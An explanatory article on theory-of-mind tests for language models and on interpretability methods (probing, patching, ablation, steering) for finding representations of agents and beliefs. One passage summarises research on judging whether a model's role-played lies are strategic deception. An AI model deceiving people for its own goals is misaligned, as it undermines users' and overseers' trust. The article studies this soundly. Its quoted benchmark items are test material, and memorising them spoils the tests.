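# Theory-of-mind tests and mechanistic searches for the concept of agency in AI models

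## What the two approaches look for

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text. Its developers choose a very large body of writing and a training procedure, which sets billions of numbers inside the program that nobody picks by hand. Much of the writing is about people who want things, hold beliefs and act on them. Keeping track of such people would help a model predict how a story continues, so researchers have looked for signs that models do this. One group gives models tests that psychologists devised for children and apes, and draws conclusions from the answers. Another group searches inside the network for patterns of numbers that represent the concept of an agent, or of what an agent believes. Both groups use the terms "theory of mind" and "agency", but they do not always mean the same things by them.

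### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others, and to predict behaviour from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978). They called these inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do. In their first experiment, they showed a chimpanzee named Sarah short videotapes of a person struggling to get bananas, then offered her two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She picked the right one in 21 of 24 trials.

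Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that Sarah understood what the actor wanted, but they also considered more mundane explanations. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film, which they ruled out by putting every object in every film. She might have recognised a sequence of events from her own life and chosen the picture that completed it. Or she might have picked what she would do in the actor's place, which requires some understanding of the actor's purpose but not of what the actor knows.

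In a false-belief test, a character in a story misses a change in the world, and the subject must say what that character believes or will do. The subject knows about the change, so it gives the wrong answer if it responds from its own point of view.

The best-known version of the theory-of-mind test comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted it from an earlier puppet play. A doll named Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, although the marble is no longer there. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is, to check that the child has followed the story. Children pass the test by about the age of four, according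 to Leslie (1994).

### Five senses of agency

"Agent" covers at least five things in this literature, and an experiment on one of them can easily pass for an experiment on another.

Linguists use "agent" for a thematic role, the part a noun plays in an event. In "Anne moved the marble", Anne is the agent (the doer) and the marble is the patient (the thing acted on). The grammatical subject is not always the agent. In "Anne received a marble from Sally", Anne is the subject, but Sally does the giving. On a loose use of the term, an agent does not have to be alive, since the wind can also move a marble.

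Animacy is the distinction that language marks between living or intentional beings and inanimate things, for instance in the choice between "who" and "which". It differs from agency because it doesn't require action, so Sally is still animate when she is asleep in a chair.

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds use "agency" in yet another sense. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, a sociable robot and God. Most of the surveys asked about one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many ratings, found two. Experience covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy. Agency covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition,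 planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated with agency at 0.82 and with experience at only 0.22, while reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience.

Experience accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for only 8%, so "agency" here names much the smaller of the two dimensions. The ratings also measure people's opinions about minds. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 26 entities and found that they put ChatGPT level with a rock on the capacity for pleasure and pain, but these ratings don't establish what ChatGPT contains. Ladak and colleagues also note rival schemes with one, three and five dimensions, so the two-dimensional scheme is convenient but not settled.

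A fourth sense of "agent", the one theory of mind needs, is a holder of beliefs and goals. Sally counts because she thinks the marble is in the basket and wants it back. Philosophers have long disputed what it takes to hold a belief, and Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives an answer that suits machines, using the example of a chess computer. From the physical stance, one predicts its moves from its circuits and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one predicts them from its program. When both are too laborious, an opponent can take the intentional stance and work out the best move given the goal of winning and the information the computer has about the board. Anything whose behaviour can be predicted well this way is an intentional system, and Dennett's later *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards". On this view, opening up the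 computer would reveal no further fact about whether it has beliefs. Much of the research on the insides of networks relies on a more demanding idea, that having a belief means having some internal state that represents the world as being a certain way.

The fifth sense is goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its pursuing a goal given what it represents about the world. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, treat adaptation as its most important sign. In their example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green. If he had a kind of grass that needed less water, he would probably water less. If he behaved the same whatever the water did, there would be little reason to say that he was watering for the sake of the grass. This kind of agency comes in degrees and varies along several dimensions.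 A fish has more of it than a thermostat, and the Go program AlphaGo pursues its goal more coherently than people pursue theirs but can do far fewer things.

### Other people's minds and the model's own goals

The first four senses concern what a model reads or writes about, and only goal-directedness, as used here, concerns the model itself. To continue a story about Mr Jones, a model may well have to represent what he wants from his lawn, but it need not want anything itself. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room without representing other agents. So evidence that a model represents agents is not by itself evidence that it is one, or vice versa.

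A language model's own beliefs and goals are unusually hard to separate from those of a character it is playing, because models take on characters so readily. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider a model that lies after a prompt has cast it as a deceptive character. They think it is unclear whether the model is trying to mislead someone or portraying a liar as instructed. They also found that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what the model itself takes to be true, in which case a statement that looks like a lie may be honest. They conclude that determining a model's own beliefs and goals is difficult at best, and that in the worst case there may be no determinate answer for current models.

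Strategic deception involves both questions because it requires a goal of one's own and a view of what somebody else believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The owner now has a false belief. The dog may have intended that, or it may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to tell is to see whether the dog keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, habit is the better explanation.

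### How a transformer computes

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. The following description comes from *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, in which the philosophers Millière and Buckner describe the picture that has emerged from research on these networks.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the text. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Researchers inspect the activations, which are the numbers at a given layer and position.

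Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. For every position, an attention head computes three smaller vectors called a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of each position it can draw on, then scales the results and turns them into weights that sum to one. The weights are softmax(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted this way. After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

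Suppose a model is given the Sally story, ending in "Sally will look for the marble in the". It predicts the next word from the vector at the last "the". Before the first layer, that vector holds little more than the word "the" and its position. If the model predicts "basket", attention heads must have brought in information from earlier in the text, perhaps about where the marble started, who left the room and what Anne did. Researchers who try to find out which heads did this, and what information they carried, are looking for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together cause a given behaviour.

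Researchers seldom expect to find one neuron for one idea. According to Millière and Buckner, single neurons often mix several features, partly because a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Researchers therefore usually look for a direction, which is a particular combination of many activations. A vector of activations can lie further one way or the other along that direction.

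### Probing, patching, ablation and steering

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to search a network. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each piece does, or they can start from a human concept and look for pieces that correspond to it. Most searches for agency or belief start from the concept and use four basic operations.

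Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might feed a model a thousand stories and train a probe to predict, from the activations at the last word, whether Sally's belief about the marble is true or false. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Sharkey and colleagues add that a probe can find only concepts already defined well enough for someone to label examples, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

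Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information to produce its answer. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and store the activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". They rerun the Germany prompt but replace one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries something that matters for the answer. With Sally, researchers would copy activations from a story in which she watches Anne move the marble into a story in which she is out of the room, and see whether the answer changes from "basket" to "box". Patching detects only what differs between the two runs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that in the capitals example it reveals nothing about the fact that the answer is a city, because that is true in both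 runs. Likewise, patching between the two Sally stories will not detect whatever the model does to treat her as having beliefs at all, because it does that in both.

Ablation removes a part of the network or sets it to zero. A researcher could switch off one attention head and check whether the model still says that Sally will look in the basket, and whether it still answers correctly that the marble is in the box. The second check matters because removing a part can put the network into a state it never encountered in training, and it may then fail at everything. If the answers don't change, the head may still help track beliefs, because many heads appear to be redundant.

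Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding the direction that separates "Sally saw the move" from "Sally did not see the move" might switch the model's prediction of where she will look to the box. A direction that merely makes the word "box" more likely would give the same result, so it would be worth repeating the test with a drawer and a cupboard.

Millière and Buckner give three conditions, drawn from the philosophy of representation, for saying that a pattern of activation represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, affect behaviour in a way that fits the task, and be able to misrepresent the thing, leading the model into error. Probing provides evidence about the first condition, and the three interventions about the second. The third gets less attention but is perhaps the most informative. If a model wrongly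 answers "box" while its activations encode Sally as having seen the move, the mistake fits the supposed representation, as we would expect if the representation were real.

### What a score shows and what a component shows

A score on a false-belief test shows that a model gives the right answers over some range of inputs. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses notation to explain the limits of this evidence. People observe an action *A* and infer a mental state *M* through some mental computation *f*. A model takes the same *A* and arrives at *M′* through *f′*. A test compares *M* with *M′*, but many different *f′* could make them equal. Saying that a model "has" theory of mind may mean only that the answers match, or it may mean that the computations match too. In the strongest sense, it may mean that the shared computation is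 really a theory of how mental states cause actions, which the reasoner uses in reverse to infer the mental state from the action.

Their example is a robot that passes the mirror test without recognising itself. In that test, an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead sees itself in a mirror, and touching its own forehead counts as self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. For language models, the corresponding worry is that they have memorised the answers. Their training data include a large part of the internet, including many academic papers. Millière and Buckner recommend treating memorisation as the null hypothesis for any impressive score, although they do not think it can explain everything these models do. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues make the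 related objection that the benchmarks do not test for a causal model linking mental states to behaviour, which is what "theory of mind" originally meant. A model can also fail a test despite having the ability, because the question is badly worded.

The two approaches could be classified using the three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the problem a system solves (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts, or here the units and weights, that carry out those steps (the implementation level). *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) equates the computational level with behaviour, the mapping from inputs to outputs. Theory-of-mind tests would then belong at the computational level,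 and mechanistic searches at the levels below it.

Ku and colleagues also assign behavioural experiments to the algorithmic level, because the pattern of a system's errors can reveal its method. In one of their examples, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. A system that counted the letters one by one would not show this gap. A false-belief test with well-chosen variations can similarly rule out some processes, even if it cannot identify which one the system uses.

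Researchers agree less about where the work on internals belongs. Ku and colleagues place activation patching and circuits at the implementation level, but Millière and Buckner place the same research at the algorithmic level because, they argue, it describes a flow of information and leaves out the engineering. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) draws a distinction that is more useful here, between studying what activations mean and studying the steps that operate on them. For example, a model could encode Sally's belief in a form that any probe can read, and researchers might still not know how the model inferred it.

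A located component has the opposite weakness to a test score. It is good evidence about one process, but the name researchers give it depends on the stimuli they used to find it. If researchers look for "agency" by contrasting sentences like "The teacher opened the window" with sentences like "The stone lay on the path", they may find a direction that separates the two sets perfectly. But the teacher is a doer, an animate being, something with a mind and a holder of goals, and the stone is none of these. The direction could stand for any of them, or for something simpler, such as verbs of movement. Adding "The wind opened the window" would help, because the wind is a doer without a mind. So would "The teacher slept", where the teacher is animate but does nothing. Separating agency from experience, in the sense of Gray and colleagues, would take sentences about God or a robot. Probes for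 false belief have the same problem. In many false-belief stories somebody leaves the room, so a probe that has learned to detect departures will look like a probe for false beliefs until researchers test it on a story in which Sally leaves and nothing is moved.

If steering along the direction changes the model's answers, then the model uses whatever the direction represents. But this doesn't show whether the direction represents agency or some other feature of the sentences used to find it. Even if comparing more sentences ruled out the other features, the direction would concern the agents described in the text. Testing whether the model has goals of its own would require changing what its actions bring about and seeing whether it acts differently.

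## False-belief stories given to language models

The Sally story works in print as well as with dolls, so researchers can give it to a language model almost unchanged and see how the model completes the last sentence. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) tried this on nine models and reported that the newest did about as well as nine-year-old children. Researchers have argued since then about what such a result means.

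### Kosinski's 40 tasks

Half of Kosinski's tasks followed the Sally plot, which psychologists call unexpected transfer. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away. The other half were unexpected-contents tasks, in which a container is mislabeled. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, so after reading the label she should believe it contains chocolate.

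GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022, completed three sentences about each story, starting afresh each time. The first was about the bag's actual contents, and the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. The second began "She believes that the bag is full of", and the model gave "chocolate" 99%. Kosinski worried that the word "believes" might reveal the answer, since people seldom mention a belief unless something is wrong with it. The third prompt therefore described Sam as delighted to have found the bag and continued "She loves eating", and the model gave "chocolate" 82%.

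The models' training data probably included the classic versions of these tests, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones. Every task also had a reversed version, such as chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn", and a model counted as solving a task only if it got all six answers right. GPT-3.5 solved every transfer task and 85% of the contents tasks, or 93% overall. A January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70%. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) solved almost none.

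Kosinski also tested two simpler explanations. One was that the model relied only on which words appeared in a story, regardless of their order, but GPT-3.5 solved just 11% of the tasks when he shuffled the words. The other was that the model always named the place where John had put the cat, which was the basket. When Kosinski added a moment partway through the story in which John watches Mark move the cat, the probability the model gave to John looking in the basket fell from 80% to 10%. He concluded that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving command of language.

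### Ullman's alterations

Later the same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested the same model on the popcorn and cat stories with small changes. Each change removed the character's reason for holding a false belief but kept most of the wording.

In the best-known example, the bag is made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". It is still labelled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label, but she can see the popcorn, so she should believe the bag contains popcorn. After "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. The change reversed the right answer but barely moved the model's probabilities, as one would expect if the model repeated the label whenever a story mentioned one.

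The indirect sentence, "She loves eating", gave a different result. The model favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%, whereas in the original story it had favoured chocolate by 82% to 14%. The bag's transparency therefore affected its answer, which would not have happened if the model had only repeated the label. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but later traced it to a stray space before "Sam finds the bag", which made "chocolate" the more likely word again.

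The table gives results for all eight alterations. The direct sentence describes what the character "believes" or "thinks", and the indirect sentence describes what Sam loves eating or where a character will look.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability, direct sentence | Probability, indirect sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
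| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | chest (the first location) | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% | 54% |

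The last row is perhaps the most damaging, because it requires no knowledge of plastic or labels. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet the model predicted that he would think it was in the basket. The items are more ambiguous than they look, though. All four cat stories still say that John, or John and Mark, do not know what happened in the room while they were away. In the version with transparent containers, a reader could take this to mean that John has not noticed the cat.

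Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it has probably memorised the answers rather than learned to multiply. He also rejected a dilemma he saw in Kosinski's paper, that either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people. He argued that people judge minds partly by how they think the behaviour came about, so we can ignore a recorded message that wishes us a nice day without being rude. In his view, a test can therefore be valid for children and still provide little evidence about a machine.

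Shapira and colleagues then ran stress tests on a wider set of tasks. According to a review by Hu and colleagues, the models again failed on adversarial versions, so Shapira's team attributed their successes to shallow heuristics. In one item, a newly hired engineer finds a hard drive that contains audio files but is labeled "video files". Her boss tells her to ignore the label, and then she reads it. Shapira's team suggested that training models to be cooperative may make them give too much weight to a label just because the story mentions it.

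### A stricter test, and other replies

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a reply in which Kosinski pointed out that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. But Kosinski also rebuilt the tests in response to criticism and published the results in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each task now had a false-belief story and three true-belief controls, in which the character has no reason to be mistaken. In the controls for the popcorn-bag story, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Each of the four stories also had a reversed version. With two questions about each of these eight stories, a model had to give 16 correct answers to solve one task. The full set had 640 prompts.

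GPT-3.5, which had solved 93% of the original tasks, now solved 20%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies. When the cousin had told Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 gave the right answer 99.6% of the time, so it passed a control much like one that GPT-3.5 had failed. The figure was lower, 88.5%, when Sam had looked inside the bag. None of the three controls for this story made the bag transparent.

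The scoring rule strongly affects these percentages, because a model must answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve a task. If errors fell at random, a model that got 98% of the prompts right would solve about 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72), and one that got 90% right would solve about 19%. Real errors probably cluster in particular stories, so this is only a rough guide, but GPT-3.5 may have got most of the 640 prompts right. The comparison with six-year-olds is also loose, because the children in those studies had not taken this 16-part test.

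Pi and colleagues gave a different reply in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), suggesting that the models might have trouble with transparency rather than belief. A model that has only read about plastic bags may not infer that someone standing in front of a clear one sees what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. This is a good explanation for the transparent-bag story, because the model still has to infer what Sam believes from what she sees, which is the point of the test. The explanation is harder to apply to the question about Mark, where the only missing fact is that people tend to remember what they have just done.

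Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, wrote to the journal that had published Kosinski's results. They found the sudden jump in performance between model generations suspicious, and proposed that developers may have trained newer models on such tasks explicitly. A model with that training should attribute false beliefs where there are none, for instance when the container is transparent. GPT-3.5 made this mistake, but a model could also pick up the habit from ordinary training text, which contains many stories about people who are wrong about something. Pang and colleagues suggest two better tests. One is to use tasks with a radically different pattern, not just new names and objects in the old plot. The other is to give an older model more training data without changing its design, and see whether it then performs as well as the newer ones.

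### How people do on the same stories

Ullman assumed that people would find his alterations trivial, but he did not test this on anyone. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight LLaMA2-70B, whose parameters anyone can download, with 1,907 people across several kinds of test. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats.

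People and all three models scored at ceiling on the ordinary false-belief stories. They did almost as well on new stories that Strachan and colleagues wrote with the same logic but different content. Keller and Eisenmann report the criticism that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training. That criticism is fair for the published tests, but the new stories make it unlikely that the models were reciting answers to particular stories. The models could still have learned the plot the stories share.

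Strachan and colleagues then gave Ullman-style alterations to the GPT models and to 757 people. The models did badly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than people, so the human failures don't excuse the models' failures. But we can no longer assume that anyone with a theory of mind will pass these items. Both people and models may have followed the familiar script or overlooked what transparency implies.

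Another test in the same study shows that a score can understate or overstate a model's ability. In one faux pas story, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, without knowing that Jill has just bought them. When asked questions such as whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 often replied that the story did not specify. This counted as wrong, and GPT-4 scored well below humans. But when Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 got every item right, so it had made the inference but had not committed to it in the original test. LLaMA2-70B outscored humans on the original test, but follow-up questions suggested that it tended to answer that the speaker did not know, regardless of the story.

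### Forty-one open models

Most of these results come from a few commercial models whose training data nobody outside the companies can inspect. Two studies by Sean Trott and colleagues use a more controlled set of stories. Trott, Jones and colleagues wrote the stories for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) and tried them on people and on one version of GPT-3. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same stories on 41 open-weight models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

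There are 12 scenarios, each with a start location, where a character leaves an object, and an end location, where somebody else moves it. Every scenario has 16 versions, because four things vary independently, with two options each:

- whether the character sees the move
- whether the last sentence is explicit ("thinks the book is in the") or implicit ("goes to get the book from the")
- which location the story mentions first
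- which location it mentions most recently

This makes 192 passages. Each passage mentions both locations exactly twice, so counting words is no help.

In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. He comes back, and the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the". The measure is the log odds of the two locations:

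log odds = log *p*(start) − log *p*(end)

Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10 (the numbers here are invented). The log odds, using natural logarithms, are log(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1. A positive value means the model gives "garage" the higher probability, which is correct here. In the version where David watches Marta move the wine, suppose the model gives "garage" 0.08 and "fridge" 0.32. The log odds are then about −1.4, and a negative value is correct for this version.

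A second invented model is strongly biased toward "fridge". It gives "garage" 0.10 and "fridge" 0.30 when David is away, and 0.04 and 0.36 when he watches. Its log odds are about −1.1 and −2.2. It answers "fridge" both times, so it gets one of the two right and scores 50%, the same as guessing. But what David saw changed its probabilities in the right direction. Trott and colleagues therefore report accuracy and sensitivity separately. They count a model as sensitive if the character's knowledge helps predict its log odds across all the passages, after allowing for the other three factors and for the number of models tested.

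Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% that a model would get by always naming the start location. The best models, from the OLMo 2 13B group, reached 74.5%, the same score as GPT-3 in the first study, although GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and these have 13 billion. People scored 82.7%. The other 27 models may also be slightly sensitive, since a small effect is hard to detect with 12 scenarios and an analysis that pooled all 41 models found a clear effect of knowledge.

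Size was the only property that predicted accuracy. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, while the amount of training text and training to follow instructions made no significant difference. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the best smaller model. Instruction-trained models improved only from an average of 59.4% to 62% when the test was posed as a question instead of an unfinished sentence.

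Humans' eight-point lead over the best models is less secure than it looks, because it depends on who counts as having paid attention. The first study recruited 1,156 people online for a dollar each and gave each of them one passage. It excluded nearly half of them, mostly for wrongly answering a question about the object's actual location. Without any exclusions, human accuracy was 55.8%. With only the answers that named neither location removed, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Trott and colleagues defend the higher figure they got after the exclusions by arguing that adults usually do almost perfectly on such tasks, and the near-perfect human scores in Strachan's study support them.

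In a second comparison, Trott and colleagues tested whether a model's log odds could account for people's answers, passage by passage. If they could, knowing what the character had seen would not improve the prediction of people's answers. For all 41 models, it improved the prediction a good deal. People's answers also differed more between the two kinds of story than any model's did.

### "Thinks" and "looks"

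In stories where a book had been moved, both people and language models were more likely to name its original location when the passage ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended "John looks for the book in the". The effect was as strong in models as in people, and it appeared whether or not John had seen the move.

One possible reason is the verb "thinks". Linguists call it non-factive because "John thinks it is in the box" can be true whether or not it is in the box, whereas "John knows it is in the box" can be true only if it is. Some have proposed that non-factive verbs like "think" also weakly suggest that the belief is false, since a speaker who agreed with John could have said "knows". If writers tend to use "thinks" for doubtful or wrong beliefs, a model could learn the association from text alone.

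The human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for this effect in people, but not for how strongly people respond to what a character has seen. They suggest that the first effect depends on a learned association with a word, while the second requires readers to keep track of the situation, including who was present when. This is plausible, but effects of the same size in people and models can have different causes. The conclusion that language statistics cannot account for the strength of the second effect applies only to models like those tested, because a stronger model trained on text might respond as strongly as people do.

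"Thinks" makes a model more likely to answer correctly in a false-belief story and incorrectly in a true-belief story, so a test that uses only false-belief stories with "thinks" will overstate models' ability. This effect may also explain part of Ullman's results. All eight of his alterations were true-belief stories, and in every one GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a higher probability after "believes" or "thinks" than after the indirect sentence. With the transparent bag, the difference was large enough to change the answer from right to wrong.

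### Models newer than GPT-4

None of these experiments tested the frontier models of 2026. Trott and colleagues left out closed models because their developers disclose too little about their training, and they accept that such models might do better. The strongest model in the other studies is GPT-4, from 2023. So 74.5% is the best score in a group of fairly small open models, and it is weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

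In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) used harder stories, with multi-layered questions of the form "I think that you believe that she knows". Even GPT-4 performed at adult level overall, and it did better than adults at six layers. Newer benchmarks also test more than a single false belief. *CogToM* (2026), for example, includes stories about third-order beliefs and stories in which an unexpected outcome gives a character a series of false beliefs.

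If a current model passed the transparent-bag test, the result would be hard to interpret, because the item has been public since February 2023. Ullman foresaw this and declined to publish a systematic set of alterations, since developers could train on it. Hu and colleagues call the problem "training away". They imagine a program that looks up products in a table and adds the correct answer whenever someone finds an error. It gets more questions right over time but never learns to multiply. Outsiders cannot tell this apart from real improvement in a closed model that its developer keeps updating, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that stay fixed.

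### Shortcuts, and what a test should match

A model might reach the right answer without representing anyone's belief. Better designs have ruled out several ways of doing so. A model that always names the most recently mentioned location gets only half of Trott and colleagues' passages right, and so does one that always assumes the character is wrong. GPT-3 favoured whichever location came first, but what the character knew still had an effect after Trott and colleagues controlled for this.

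A subtler shortcut relies on knowledge of the world. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually there. Reversed stories control for this, and so does Trott's method of comparing the same objects and places with and without the character present.

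Cues in the wording are harder to remove. In Trott's story about Sean and his book, Sean leaves the room in both versions, so his leaving doesn't give the answer away. But in one version he "watches" Anna move the book, and in the other she moves it "while he is away". A model could learn from other stories that "while he is away" is usually followed by the character looking in the old place. It is not obvious when such a rule stops being a shortcut. If it also covered people who are asleep, facing the wall or on the phone, and no longer applied once someone told them what had happened, it would be close to the rule that people believe what they have seen or heard.

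The wording can also make a test unfair to the model. Children watching a puppet show choose what to attend to, but the writer of a story chooses which details the reader sees. Hu and colleagues point out that the hard-drive story calls the label's contents confusing, which may lead a reader to expect a confused character before the boss says anything. Extra clauses also add demands unrelated to belief, such as keeping track of more people or reasoning about materials, and a model may fail because of one of these. Developmental psychologists had the same problem with young children, some of whom showed signs of understanding false belief once researchers simplified other parts of the tasks.

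Hu and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to the difference between matching people's answers and matching their computations. Most researchers who credit models with theory of mind have shown that the models give the same answers as people. Most who deny it have used altered stories to argue that the models do not compute those answers as people do. Both groups could be right. Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation, because nobody can list every situation in which theory of mind matters, just as nobody can test every multiplication.

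That requires a proposal about what the human computation is. The one they discuss most is inverse planning, in which an observer reasons back from actions to mental states with Bayes' rule:

*P*(mental state | action) ∝ *P*(action | mental state) × *P*(mental state)

If Sally walks past a nearby café to one further off, she may prefer the second café or believe that the first is closed. Either would explain her choice, so both become more likely. If we then learn that she has just seen people drinking coffee in the first café, it becomes less likely that she believes it is closed and more likely that she prefers the second. A model that reasons in this way should adjust its answer whenever a story changes what someone has seen or wants. The stories in BigToM, which Hu and colleagues recommend, follow a causal graph linking what a character observes, believes, wants and does, so researchers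 can vary one part and check whether the model's prediction about another changes as it should.

It is less clear why a machine would have to use the human method. Keller and Eisenmann cite work arguing that human theory of mind already varies with culture and neurological differences, and that we should expect a language model to show its own form of it. Dennett's view considers only whether treating something as having beliefs predicts its behaviour, so the method would not matter. Hu and colleagues can reply that the method determines how a model handles stories that no benchmark includes. They see studying a network's internals as one way to find out which method a model uses, but warn that researchers must still decide what would count as a belief before they can look for one.

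## Strategic games against an opponent

A reader of the Sally story only has to predict what another person will do, while a player in a game has to act on that prediction. The result depends on both players' moves, so a correct prediction helps only if the player uses it to choose a move. Some researchers have therefore moved from stories, where a small change of wording can reverse a model's answer, to repeated games in which the opponent's moves are new each time.

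### Predicting an opponent and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. They measure the first by the percentage of an opponent's moves that a model predicts correctly. They measure the second by regret:

regret = Σ (*r\**ₜ − *r*ₜ)

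Here *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t*, and *r\**ₜ is what the best response to that particular opponent would have earned.

The simplest test was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for 100 rounds. If the opponent always plays rock, paper wins every time. A win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random averages 0, which is 1 point per round below the best possible score. This gap is called regret. LLaMA-2 70B had a regret of 0.97, so it played about as well as a random player. When asked, it correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves, and acting on those predictions would have reduced its regret to 0.05. Llama 3 70B did better, but its regret was 0.24 even when the prompt included the opponent's next move. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs had a regret of 0.08.

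Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. Psychologists can assume that a person who correctly predicts where Sally will search would use the same understanding to hide a marble from her, but researchers can't assume this of a language model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem a gap between knowing and doing.

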